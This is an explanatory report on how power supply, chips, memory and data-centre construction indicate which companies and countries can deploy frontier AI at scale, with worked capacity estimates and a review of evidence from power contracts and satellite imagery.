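# Physical infrastructure as an indicator of who can deploy frontier AI

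## What does it take to deploy a frontier model, and what could show who is able to?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies that run them for the public depend on power supplies, buildings, specialised chips and memory, and the factories that make and assemble the hardware. Public comparisons of AI developers and countries often use test scores. Some analysts think physical infrastructure is a better guide to who can deploy advanced AI at scale, since a company or country with little of it may build an excellent model but be unable to run it for many users. Building a model and running it for millions of people have different requirements, so whether these analysts are right depends partly on which of the two "having frontier AI" means.

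### Training, inference and compute

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. During training, the program processes large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Deployment means running a trained model to do work for users, as distinct from training it or developing its successor. Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time it produces output. Output is usually measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which also uses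 computation.

Compute is the amount of computation available or used. It comes from accelerators, which are chips for AI computation such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. How much compute a company has depends on how many accelerators it can use, of what type, and how busy it keeps them. Two researchers at the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of training with a formula whose core is:

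chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An Nvidia H800 has a peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision usually assumed in such estimates. At 30% utilisation, which is within the assumed range, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 94 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 100,000 chips. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs between $140 million and $280 million.

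A California law of September 2025 defines "frontier models" as general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A fixed threshold suits a statute, but it identifies the leading models poorly. As more developers pass it, it includes models well behind the best, and it excludes any very capable model that needed less compute. For questions about deployment, the relative sense of "frontier model", one of the most capable models at a given time, is more useful.

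People usually identify frontier models using benchmarks, which are standardised tests that compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A high score is evidence of what a model can do, though the score can be too high if the test questions were in the training data. The score doesn't measure how many copies of the model the developer can run at once.

### Building a model, serving a few users, serving millions

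Building a frontier model takes a roughly fixed, one-time amount of computation. A developer with half as many chips can train for about twice as long, though it will finish later than its rivals. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training run accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

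A developer that follows the leaders can skip some of the experiments by learning from publications and rumours which ideas work. It can also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with such savings, but Z.ai's is not, and three companies are too few to show how large the savings are. Still, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with about $5 billion at OpenAI. The two smaller sums were evidently enough to develop commercially usable models, though ones some way behind the frontier.

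Serving a finished model to a few users takes only enough accelerators to hold it in memory and handle a small flow of requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek was near this position in April 2026, when it launched its flagship V4-Pro. *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices* (Sultan and Baptista, 2026) reports that DeepSeek priced the model at up to 12 times its lesser Flash version and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". The 75% price cut came a month later, and DeepSeek did not disclose whether a better supply of chips was the reason.

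However, a narrow release does not always mean a shortage of chips. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it kept the model from general release because of its large increase in capabilities. The company instead used the model in a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited set of partners. In June 2026 it offered one underlying model under two names and limited access to each differently. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the cybersecurity safeguards, went only to organisations that had passed an approval process, so its number of users did not indicate how many chips Anthropic had. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, but Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would move it from standard subscriptions to a credits system after June 22, until supply caught up with demand.

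To serve millions of people, a provider needs enough capacity each minute to handle that minute's requests. It cannot make up a shortfall by running for longer, as a developer can in training. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. Demand per user was also growing, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens than ordinary chat. Traffic through OpenAI's interface for business customers and developers rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. OpenAI dropped its video app Sora, partly to free compute for other products.

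Anthropic had more trouble. Its programming interface was up 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8, while established cloud providers typically manage 99.99%, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Over 90 days, those rates mean almost 23 hours of outage for Anthropic and 13 minutes for a cloud provider. Not every outage comes from a lack of chips, but Anthropic was also rationing use at peak hours. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down. Even so, Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April. The shortage evidently limited use of Anthropic's models but did not stop the company growing.

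### What a useful indicator would have to do

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing it is used to predict, as building permits change before the supply of houses. A measure used to forecast who will be able to serve a frontier model widely should change early, be hard to fake and be visible from outside. It should also track the binding constraint, which is the input that currently limits output no matter how much of the other inputs is available.

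Anthropic's expansion shows some of what an outsider can see in advance. In November 2025 the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Announcements come early, but they are easy to make and easy to drop. The financing that followed is firmer evidence. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. About $35 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs, which Anthropic has committed to lease for five years. (A gigawatt is one billion watts, and the industry now measures large chip orders by the power the chips draw.) Investors provided the other $15.2 billion, for five data centres, before construction began.

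Commitments like these would be hard to fake. Some lenders to the chip deal charge 8.5% interest, and the equipment and buildings serve as collateral. Outsiders can also see many of the details, including the planned capacity of individual sites, such as 378 megawatts at Lake Mariner and 207 at Barber Lake. But they cannot tell from the loans how Anthropic will use the chips, because the same accelerators can often train new models or serve existing ones.

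The binding constraint is the most demanding of the four tests. Epoch AI concludes from the same deals that money is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term, because investors lend readily against a lab's long-term payments when a large supplier shares the risk. If so, a lab's borrowing matters mainly as evidence of the chips and buildings it will pay for. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and finds bottlenecks at every stage of its production, including chip factories, advanced packaging (which joins processor and memory into one unit), high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory beside the processor), power generation and grid connections. In the strict sense, these seldom all bind the same company at once. An analyst who counts power contracts while a memory shortage is holding up the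 chips will overestimate deployment, and the scarce input may be different a year later.

Benchmark scores meet some of these tests. They are public and often appear on the day a model comes out, early enough to be useful. But they are easier to inflate than a construction loan. A larger weakness is that they measure a model's quality, which is what limits deployment only for some developers, such as one with plenty of chips but a model that few people want.

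### Heim's factory and its AI workers

Probably the best-known case for looking at infrastructure is Lennart Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025). Heim, who then led the compute team at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and argued that this would matter less than people feared. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, but in Heim's view a Chinese model at the top of the rankings would not prove that the controls had failed. He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many units or experiment with many designs, and its cost per unit is higher because it spreads its fixed costs over less output. Similarly, a country short of chips can gather enough of them for one important training run.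 According to the version published by RAND, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how widely they can deploy them.

Heim then asks the reader to think of AI systems as remote colleagues whom one never meets in person. Each of these AI workers needs compute for as long as it works, so the number that an economy can employ depends on its stock of compute. Heim gives no equation, but the argument amounts to

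N = s × C ÷ w

where N is the number of AI workers, C the total compute, s the share of it that goes to inference, and w the compute that keeps one worker busy. With s and w equal, a country with twice the compute fields twice the workers. Heim adds that the advantage compounds, because some of the workers will do AI research and others will raise productivity across the economy.

Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The step from compute to workers is close to arithmetic, as long as the two countries' models are about equally good and need about the same compute to run. But s varies, and it can be low even at a company with a popular product. Press reports collected by Epoch AI imply that inference took between a quarter and a third of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Heim predicts the compounding but offers no measurements of it, and the prediction assumes that firms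 find useful work for all the extra AI workers. Heim, who was arguing for keeping the export controls, says only that the true measure of leadership "might" lie in deployment at scale. The factory comparison could also become outdated. Training has gone from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and Heim notes that if this continues, the controls may become more effective. At some point, they could put even a single flagship model out of reach.

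Two objections would trouble a forecaster more, because they suggest that C and w can change. The first is that compute goes to whoever has the model people want. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in run-rate revenue when it announced the programme that attracted nearly $50 billion of debt, and SpaceX, which built data centres quickly, now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, Epoch AI reports. A lot of capacity could change hands this way, since OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a good model comes first and the infrastructure follows, benchmark scores would be the earlier signal. The second objection is that technical breakthroughs change how much compute a task needs. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs only 27% of its predecessor's computation per token on very long texts, according to NVIDIA. A chip count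 made before such an improvement would understate the work that the same chips can do after it.

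## How does electrical power become AI work done for users?

Heim's argument starts from a stock of compute. Outsiders usually have to estimate that stock from something they know, such as how much power a site can draw. Each step from power to finished work is a simple multiplication or division, but the factors differ so much between companies, chips and models that a gigawatt can support very different amounts of work.

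### From the grid connection to the chips

A data centre's computers get only part of the electricity it draws. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment take the rest. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole site's power to the power that reaches the computers, so

IT power = facility power ÷ PUE

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. A one-gigawatt site would therefore have 714 to 833 megawatts for its computers. The peak value matters more for capacity than the yearly average (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), because the site must be able to cool its chips on the hottest days.

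The accelerators share the IT power with ordinary processors, networking equipment and storage. This gives

chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × overhead)

For servers without NVIDIA chips, Epoch AI uses an overhead of 1.74, which it takes from the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs. Rated power is a maximum, and chips often draw less, so some operators install more chips than the ratings would allow. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises power-management software that lets operators run up to 40% more GPUs on the same power.

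### From chips to tokens

How fast a chip works depends on its peak computing speed and on its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can read data from the memory beside it. For a whole site,

peak speed = chips × peak operations per second per chip

total bandwidth = chips × memory bandwidth per chip

The two matter at different moments. When a request arrives, the model first reads the input. It can process many input tokens in parallel, so arithmetic is usually the limit. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the connection strengths learned in training) from memory. Most large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, called the active parameters. Rough upper limits are

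reading: tokens per second ≤ peak operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

writing, for one user: tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes fetched per token

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter.

Real systems fall well short of both limits. *InferenceX Articles*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, estimates the memory limit for GLM-5, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. A server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes a second from memory. GLM-5 in a compressed format needs about 21 gigabytes per token, so a single user could in theory get about 3,000 tokens a second. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the fastest conventional result in SemiAnalysis' data was 181 tokens a second, on a newer system. TileRT, a specialised program, reached 340 on the B200 server with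 a version of the model that takes twice as many bytes. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall mainly to delays as the GPU starts and stops many small programs for each token. The actual rate is the limit multiplied by the utilisation, which is the fraction of the limit that the system achieves.

Providers get more output from each chip by batching, or processing several users' requests together. One fetch of the parameters can then serve many users, though each waits longer for every token. In one of SemiAnalysis' configurations, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Because each user was also receiving tokens about ten times as fast, the number of users per GPU fell about 300-fold. A company can therefore serve many more people with the same chips by slowing the service, so a capacity estimate means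 little unless it states the speed per user.

The remaining steps are

inference chips = chips × share used for inference

tokens per second = inference chips × tokens per second per chip

simultaneous agents = tokens per second ÷ average tokens per second per agent

Companies seldom publish how much of their compute goes to inference, and the press reports that put inference at a quarter to a third of OpenAI's compute spending are for 2024. It is also hard to say which company the compute should be attributed to. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies but also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Some use of OpenAI's models runs on chips that aren't counted in OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models would add about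 25% to that total, and at most 50%.

### The scarcest input sets the limit

The formulas for power give the number of chips that a site could run. It also needs to have the chips, and buildings that can house and cool them. Expressed in the same unit,

chips running = min(chips the power can supply, chips installed, chips the buildings can cool, ...)

Adding the inputs together would be a mistake, because each chip needs all of them at once. The binding constraint is whichever input gives the smallest number. Suppose a company has power for 100,000 chips and buildings for 80,000, but has received only 60,000:

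| Change | Power for | Buildings for | Chips received | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Double the power | 200,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Double the buildings | 100,000 | 160,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Double the chips | 100,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |

Doubling the power adds nothing. Doubling the chips adds a third, after which the buildings become the binding constraint and 40,000 chips sit idle.

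The gap between purchased and installed chips can be large. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e, a unit that counts chips by peak speed relative to one Nvidia H100) by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating, depending on whether installation took two quarters or one. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install its hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

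Another problem is that analysts who have only national or company-wide totals will tend to overestimate capacity, because the power and the chips may be at different sites. If one site has power for 100,000 chips but only 40,000 chips, and another has power for 40,000 but holds 100,000, the totals suggest that 140,000 chips can run. Only 80,000 can, unless the company moves the spare chips. Analysts need to take the smaller of the two numbers at each site before adding the sites together.

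A similar limit applies inside a server. An accelerator's memory has to hold both the model's parameters and a record of each conversation, known as the KV cache, that saves the model from rereading everything at every step. Thus

agents per server ≤ (memory − space for parameters) ÷ cache per agent

In tests reported in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a server with B300 GPUs had room for about 43 million tokens of cached conversation, compared with 22 million for one with B200s. The B300 server has only 50% more memory, but the parameters take up the same space in both, so a larger share is left for the cache. With 384 agent sessions running, the B300 server found 91% of the cached input it needed in its fast memory. The B200 server found only 73% with 196 sessions and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

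### One gigawatt, worked through

A hypothetical site draws one gigawatt and contains only NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, which work in racks of 72. The GPUs run DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token.

The number of GPUs a one-gigawatt site can run is already uncertain. A GB300 GPU has a rated power of about 1.4 kilowatts. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.74 gives about 2.4 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, so at a PUE of 1.4 the site can run 293,000 GPUs. SemiAnalysis publishes the GB300's output per chip and per megawatt, which together imply 2.12 kilowatts of site power per GPU, or 472,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's factor comes from the previous generation of racks, which may explain part of the difference.

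Two benchmarks help estimate how many AI agents a chip can serve by replaying recorded sessions of agents writing software. In AgentPerf, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, testers add agents until the service becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 GPU when three quarters of requests get at least 30 tokens a second and 95% get their first token within ten seconds. In one test using the other benchmark, AgentX, eight B300 GPUs handled 384 sessions, or 48 per GPU, though AgentX has longer sessions and a different speed target.

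Multiplying the number of agents by 30 tokens a second would overstate their total output, because agents spend part of their time waiting. The median output in the recorded sessions is about 150 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*. Writing 150 tokens at 30 a second takes five seconds. The agent then waits about one second for a tool, such as a program that tests its code, and up to ten seconds for the next answer to begin, so it averages between 9 and 25 tokens a second. Longer answers involve relatively less waiting, so 10 to 30 is a reasonable range for each agent.

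| Step | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1 GW | 1 GW | Given |
| IT power | 714 MW | 833 MW | PUE of 1.4 or 1.2 |
| GB300 GPUs | 293,000 | 472,000 | Epoch AI's overhead, or SemiAnalysis' power per GPU |
| Peak speed | 0.7 million H100e | 1.2 million H100e | About 2.5 H100e per GPU |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.3 million TB/s | 3.8 million TB/s | About 8 TB/s per GPU |
| GPUs used for inference | 73,000 | 236,000 | A quarter or a half |
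| Simultaneous agents | 3.5 million | 13.6 million | 48 or 57.5 per GPU |
| Output tokens per second | 35 million | 410 million | 10 or 30 per agent |

The inference share is an assumption, with OpenAI's reported share in 2024 as the low end. The number of users the site could support depends on what fraction of them are active at the busiest moment. If one in 20 is running a single agent at that moment, the site could support between 70 and 270 million users.

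The benchmark results already account for utilisation. Each GPU generates roughly 500 to 1,700 tokens a second, whereas dividing its peak speed by the arithmetic needed per token gives about 50,000. Some of the remaining capacity goes to processing new input, but most goes unused, so peak speed is a poor way to estimate the number of users.

The range is also too narrow. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 software itself, so a less expert operator would probably support fewer agents, but better software could raise the number on the same chips. Model size also matters. Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. In a common compressed format, Kimi K3's parameters fill more than five GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, compared with about three for V4-Pro.

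Faster service would reduce the number of users much further. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses CoreWeave's tests of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to the GB300, running the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. At 300 tokens a second per user, the new system generated 96,446 tokens a second per megawatt of site power. A gigawatt devoted entirely to inference would therefore support about 320,000 users at that speed, compared with only about 60,000 using GB300s.

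NVIDIA also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, but scaling that to 61 million agents per gigawatt would greatly overstate what a one-gigawatt site can support. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that those megawatts cover only the GPUs and their memory, not other processors, networking or cooling. The multiplication also assumes that the whole site does inference.

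The other mistake is to count every "token" as output. SemiAnalysis lists 8.1 million tokens a second per megawatt for GB300s running GLM 5.3 in AgentX, at 130 tokens a second per user. Nearly all of these must be input tokens, most of which the system took from its cache. It was handling only about 48 sessions, which at 130 tokens a second each could write at most about 6,200 tokens a second in total, while the listed rate for a single chip is over 17,000. Counting all the listed tokens as output would give 8.1 billion a second for the gigawatt, about 20 times the high estimate above.

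### Equal power, unequal compute

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 900 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt.

The Horinger figure is IT power, but OpenAI's may not be. OpenAI described its figure as total data-centre capacity, and Epoch AI assumes this means IT power because the industry usually reports capacity that way. If it means facility power, OpenAI had up to 30% less compute, and only about 630 H100e per megawatt of facility power. Its IT power would be smaller in the same proportion, so it would still have about 900 H100e per megawatt of IT power, and the comparison with Horinger would still hold.

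Most of the gap probably comes from the chips. Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, while most of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 came from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Empty racks may also explain some of the gap. Epoch AI reduces its chip count at Horinger to match a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. If Epoch AI's power estimate assumes full racks, a full site would reach about 630 H100e per megawatt, still well below OpenAI's figure.

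OpenAI's ratio used to be much lower. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 500 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023 and 670 a year later. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of the next two years, but its compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips did more computation per watt. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI memo, and Epoch AI thinks it had a million H100e or more, which is at least 700 per megawatt. Many of its chips were Amazon's Trainium2, which is less energy-efficient than Blackwell. Power is therefore a fair guide to compute when two companies use chips of similar type and age, but it can be off by a factor of two between American and Chinese sites.

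### What H100-equivalents leave out

Converting chips to H100e corrects for differences in peak speed but not in memory bandwidth or capacity, which often limit how fast a model writes and how many agents a server can hold. A chip's H100e rating is its peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because most frontier training runs use them, and notes that inference more often uses 4-bit ones.

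H100e can be a misleading measure of NVIDIA's H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with American export controls on China. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving models. If so, H100e understates what those chips can do for users by a factor of more than six.

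For older chips running very large models, the error goes the other way. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so a GB300 GPU counts as about 2.5 H200s. But on V4-Pro, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 GPU and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists between 2,982 and 11,814 tokens a second per GB300 GPU, depending on the speed each user gets, and 70 per H200 in a system that was handling about one request at a time.

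Software tuning, as well as memory, explains part of the gap between the H200 and the GB300. Quilici and colleagues write that NVIDIA and the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, had not focused on making Kimi K3 run well on the H200's generation of chips. In AgentPerf, NVIDIA submitted its own tuned setup for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis prepared the H200 setup. More engineering would narrow the gap, so software may be the binding constraint for some owners of older chips.

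Even between two new systems, the ratio depends on the workload and the speed per user. Ibarra and colleagues find that Vera Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200. NVIDIA measured a ratio of up to 30 on long agent sessions at 160 tokens a second. The ratio can be very large when the older system is near its maximum speed and serves very few users. Measured output per chip, for a similar model at a similar speed, is a safer basis for estimating inference capacity than H100e, which is better kept for rough comparisons of training capacity.

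## What do power contracts and construction sites show?

An analyst estimating how much AI work a company could do next year has to start from sites that are unfinished or don't exist yet. Electricity is a useful indicator because companies arrange it years ahead and leave public evidence, such as utility requests, permit applications and buildings that satellites can photograph. But many of these projects will open late or never, and much of the disagreement about AI's power supply comes from people counting projects at different stages.

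### From announcement to live power

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest. The times are rough, and projects can skip stages. For instance, a site that generates all its own electricity needs no grid connection.

| Evidence | What it commits | Time before operation |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Nobody to anything | 1 to 5 years, or never |
| Grid connection request | The developer to a study fee | 2 to 7 years |
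| Air permit for on-site turbines | The owner to emission limits, if it builds | 1 to 3 years |
| Power purchase agreement | The buyer to pay for electricity and the supplier to deliver it | Months for an existing plant, 4 years or more for a new gas plant on the grid |
| Signed connection agreement | The developer to deposits and often minimum payments, and the utility to a connection | 1 to 3 years, often more |
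| Building under construction | The owner's money, much of it already spent | 1 to 2 years from groundworks, about 5 months from a finished roof |
| Energised load | Power is flowing to the computers | None |

New developers often announce projects for publicity. Energy Abundance, for example, announced Data City, a 5 GW campus, and said 300 MW would open in 2026. SemiAnalysis analysts Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found no later news of it and no sign of work in satellite images. They add that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data centre. TechInsights, in *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026), expects the world to add a little over 100 GW of capacity in five years, about half of what companies had announced. Even projects close to their opening date slip. Of 110 projects due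 in 2025, 26% ran late and developers quietly changed the dates of 10%, according to a report by the data firm Sightline Climate that Semafor covered.

A connection request asks a utility or grid operator to study whether it can supply a site. Requests have been cheap to file, so a developer who wants one data centre can file in several places and build wherever power comes first. Landowners can also file, hoping to sell the site. Each request counts in full towards the total. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that in April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of them from data centres. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis classes 311 GW of the requests as phantom demand.

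Texas has since made filing harder. Under Senate Bill 6, developers must show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for the study and accept mandatory cuts to their power supply at times. Speculative filings then slowed, though $100,000 is still little for a project worth billions. Queues like this one may also explain some alarming headlines, such as TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* from November 2026, which makes sense only if "demand" includes many unbuilt projects.

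An air permit lets an owner run generators within emission limits but does not oblige anyone to buy them. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) report that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its permit in under four weeks for a $900 fee. The Nexus Hubbard campus applied for a permit covering 5,230 MW of generators but had contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW. An analyst who relied on permits would also have missed the turbines for Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) built in Memphis, because Mississippi let them run for up to a year as "temporary" units with no air permit. Holbrook and colleagues give more weight to firm gas contracts and pipeline applications, which cost more and are harder to reuse elsewhere.

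Both parties to a power purchase agreement have money at stake, but the plant may be unbuilt or far from the data centre. Its rated output can also overstate the power it can dependably supply. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect developers to add more than 20 GW each of solar panels and batteries to the US grid every year, but estimate that all new sources together will add barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year. This is because solar plants all stop producing at about the same time and batteries run down after a few hours. Power plant projects can also collapse late in development. In PJM, the largest US grid region, projects totalling about 24 GW have collapsed since 2020 after signing full connection agreements.

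Data centres with signed connection agreements face a different risk, that the utility will connect them late. Developers increasingly have to post large letters of credit or promise minimum payments, while many utilities pay no penalty for missing the connection date. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that first agree to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later postpone to 2029 because they cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner.

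Once a building is going up, delay is more likely than cancellation. SynMax, a satellite analytics company, judged that about 40% of the American AI data centre sites it examined were at risk of delay, many by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied it. Press releases about construction also need careful reading. The Information noted that when the developer Crusoe said it had "topped off" the eighth building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, this meant only that the structural frame was up.

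Live power is the strongest evidence, but it doesn't prove steady output. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting cited in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI estimates that even sites working normally draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

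### Measuring a site from outside

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling capacity has to roughly match its power supply. Most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate the size of sites whose owners disclose little. Its analysts find a site through news, permits or other databases, then look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which a warehouse of the same size would lack.

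The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products converts the measurements into the heat each unit can remove. Then

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies about 212 MW. Cooling capacity includes an overhead for heat from lighting and power supplies, and it falls between IT power and total facility power. With Epoch AI's usual PUE of 1.2 for Google, the computers could therefore draw between about 175 and 210 MW.

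Epoch AI estimates cost at a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, the Omaha building would cost about $7 billion to $8 billion. Its compute is harder to estimate because Epoch AI seldom knows which chips are inside and usually infers them from what the owner bought a quarter earlier.

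Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Those comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used some of the same data to tune it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 500 MW would usually have between about 360 and 700 MW. Estimates based on product specifications can be off by up to a factor of two.

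Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's model first gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Backup generators, whose capacity appears in air permits, used to be a good check on a site's peak power, but some of the largest AI sites now have far too few to carry their full load. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio has none, according to Ontiveros and colleagues.

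Combining several sources can narrow the range of estimates for a site's power. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at Abilene, based on company statements, cooling equipment, chips and other evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Companies' own statements are weaker evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a developer's statements with satellite images of a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, said in October 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December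 2026. The study's author, who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The study found that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site, in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The company later removed some of them.

The study also gives analysts a sequence of construction stages to follow, from clearing the land through foundations, steel, roof and cladding to cooling equipment and substations. But Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because they don't show the number or type of chips or how much power the chips use. The study's author agrees that the images don't show chips but thinks they can still support a rough capacity estimate. Thermal images might eventually help distinguish a working building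 from a finished but idle one.

The user's name is often missing as well. Cloud companies may keep secret which AI company rents a building, or how much of it. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 MW are probably missing from it.

### How fast the sites grow, and how late they are

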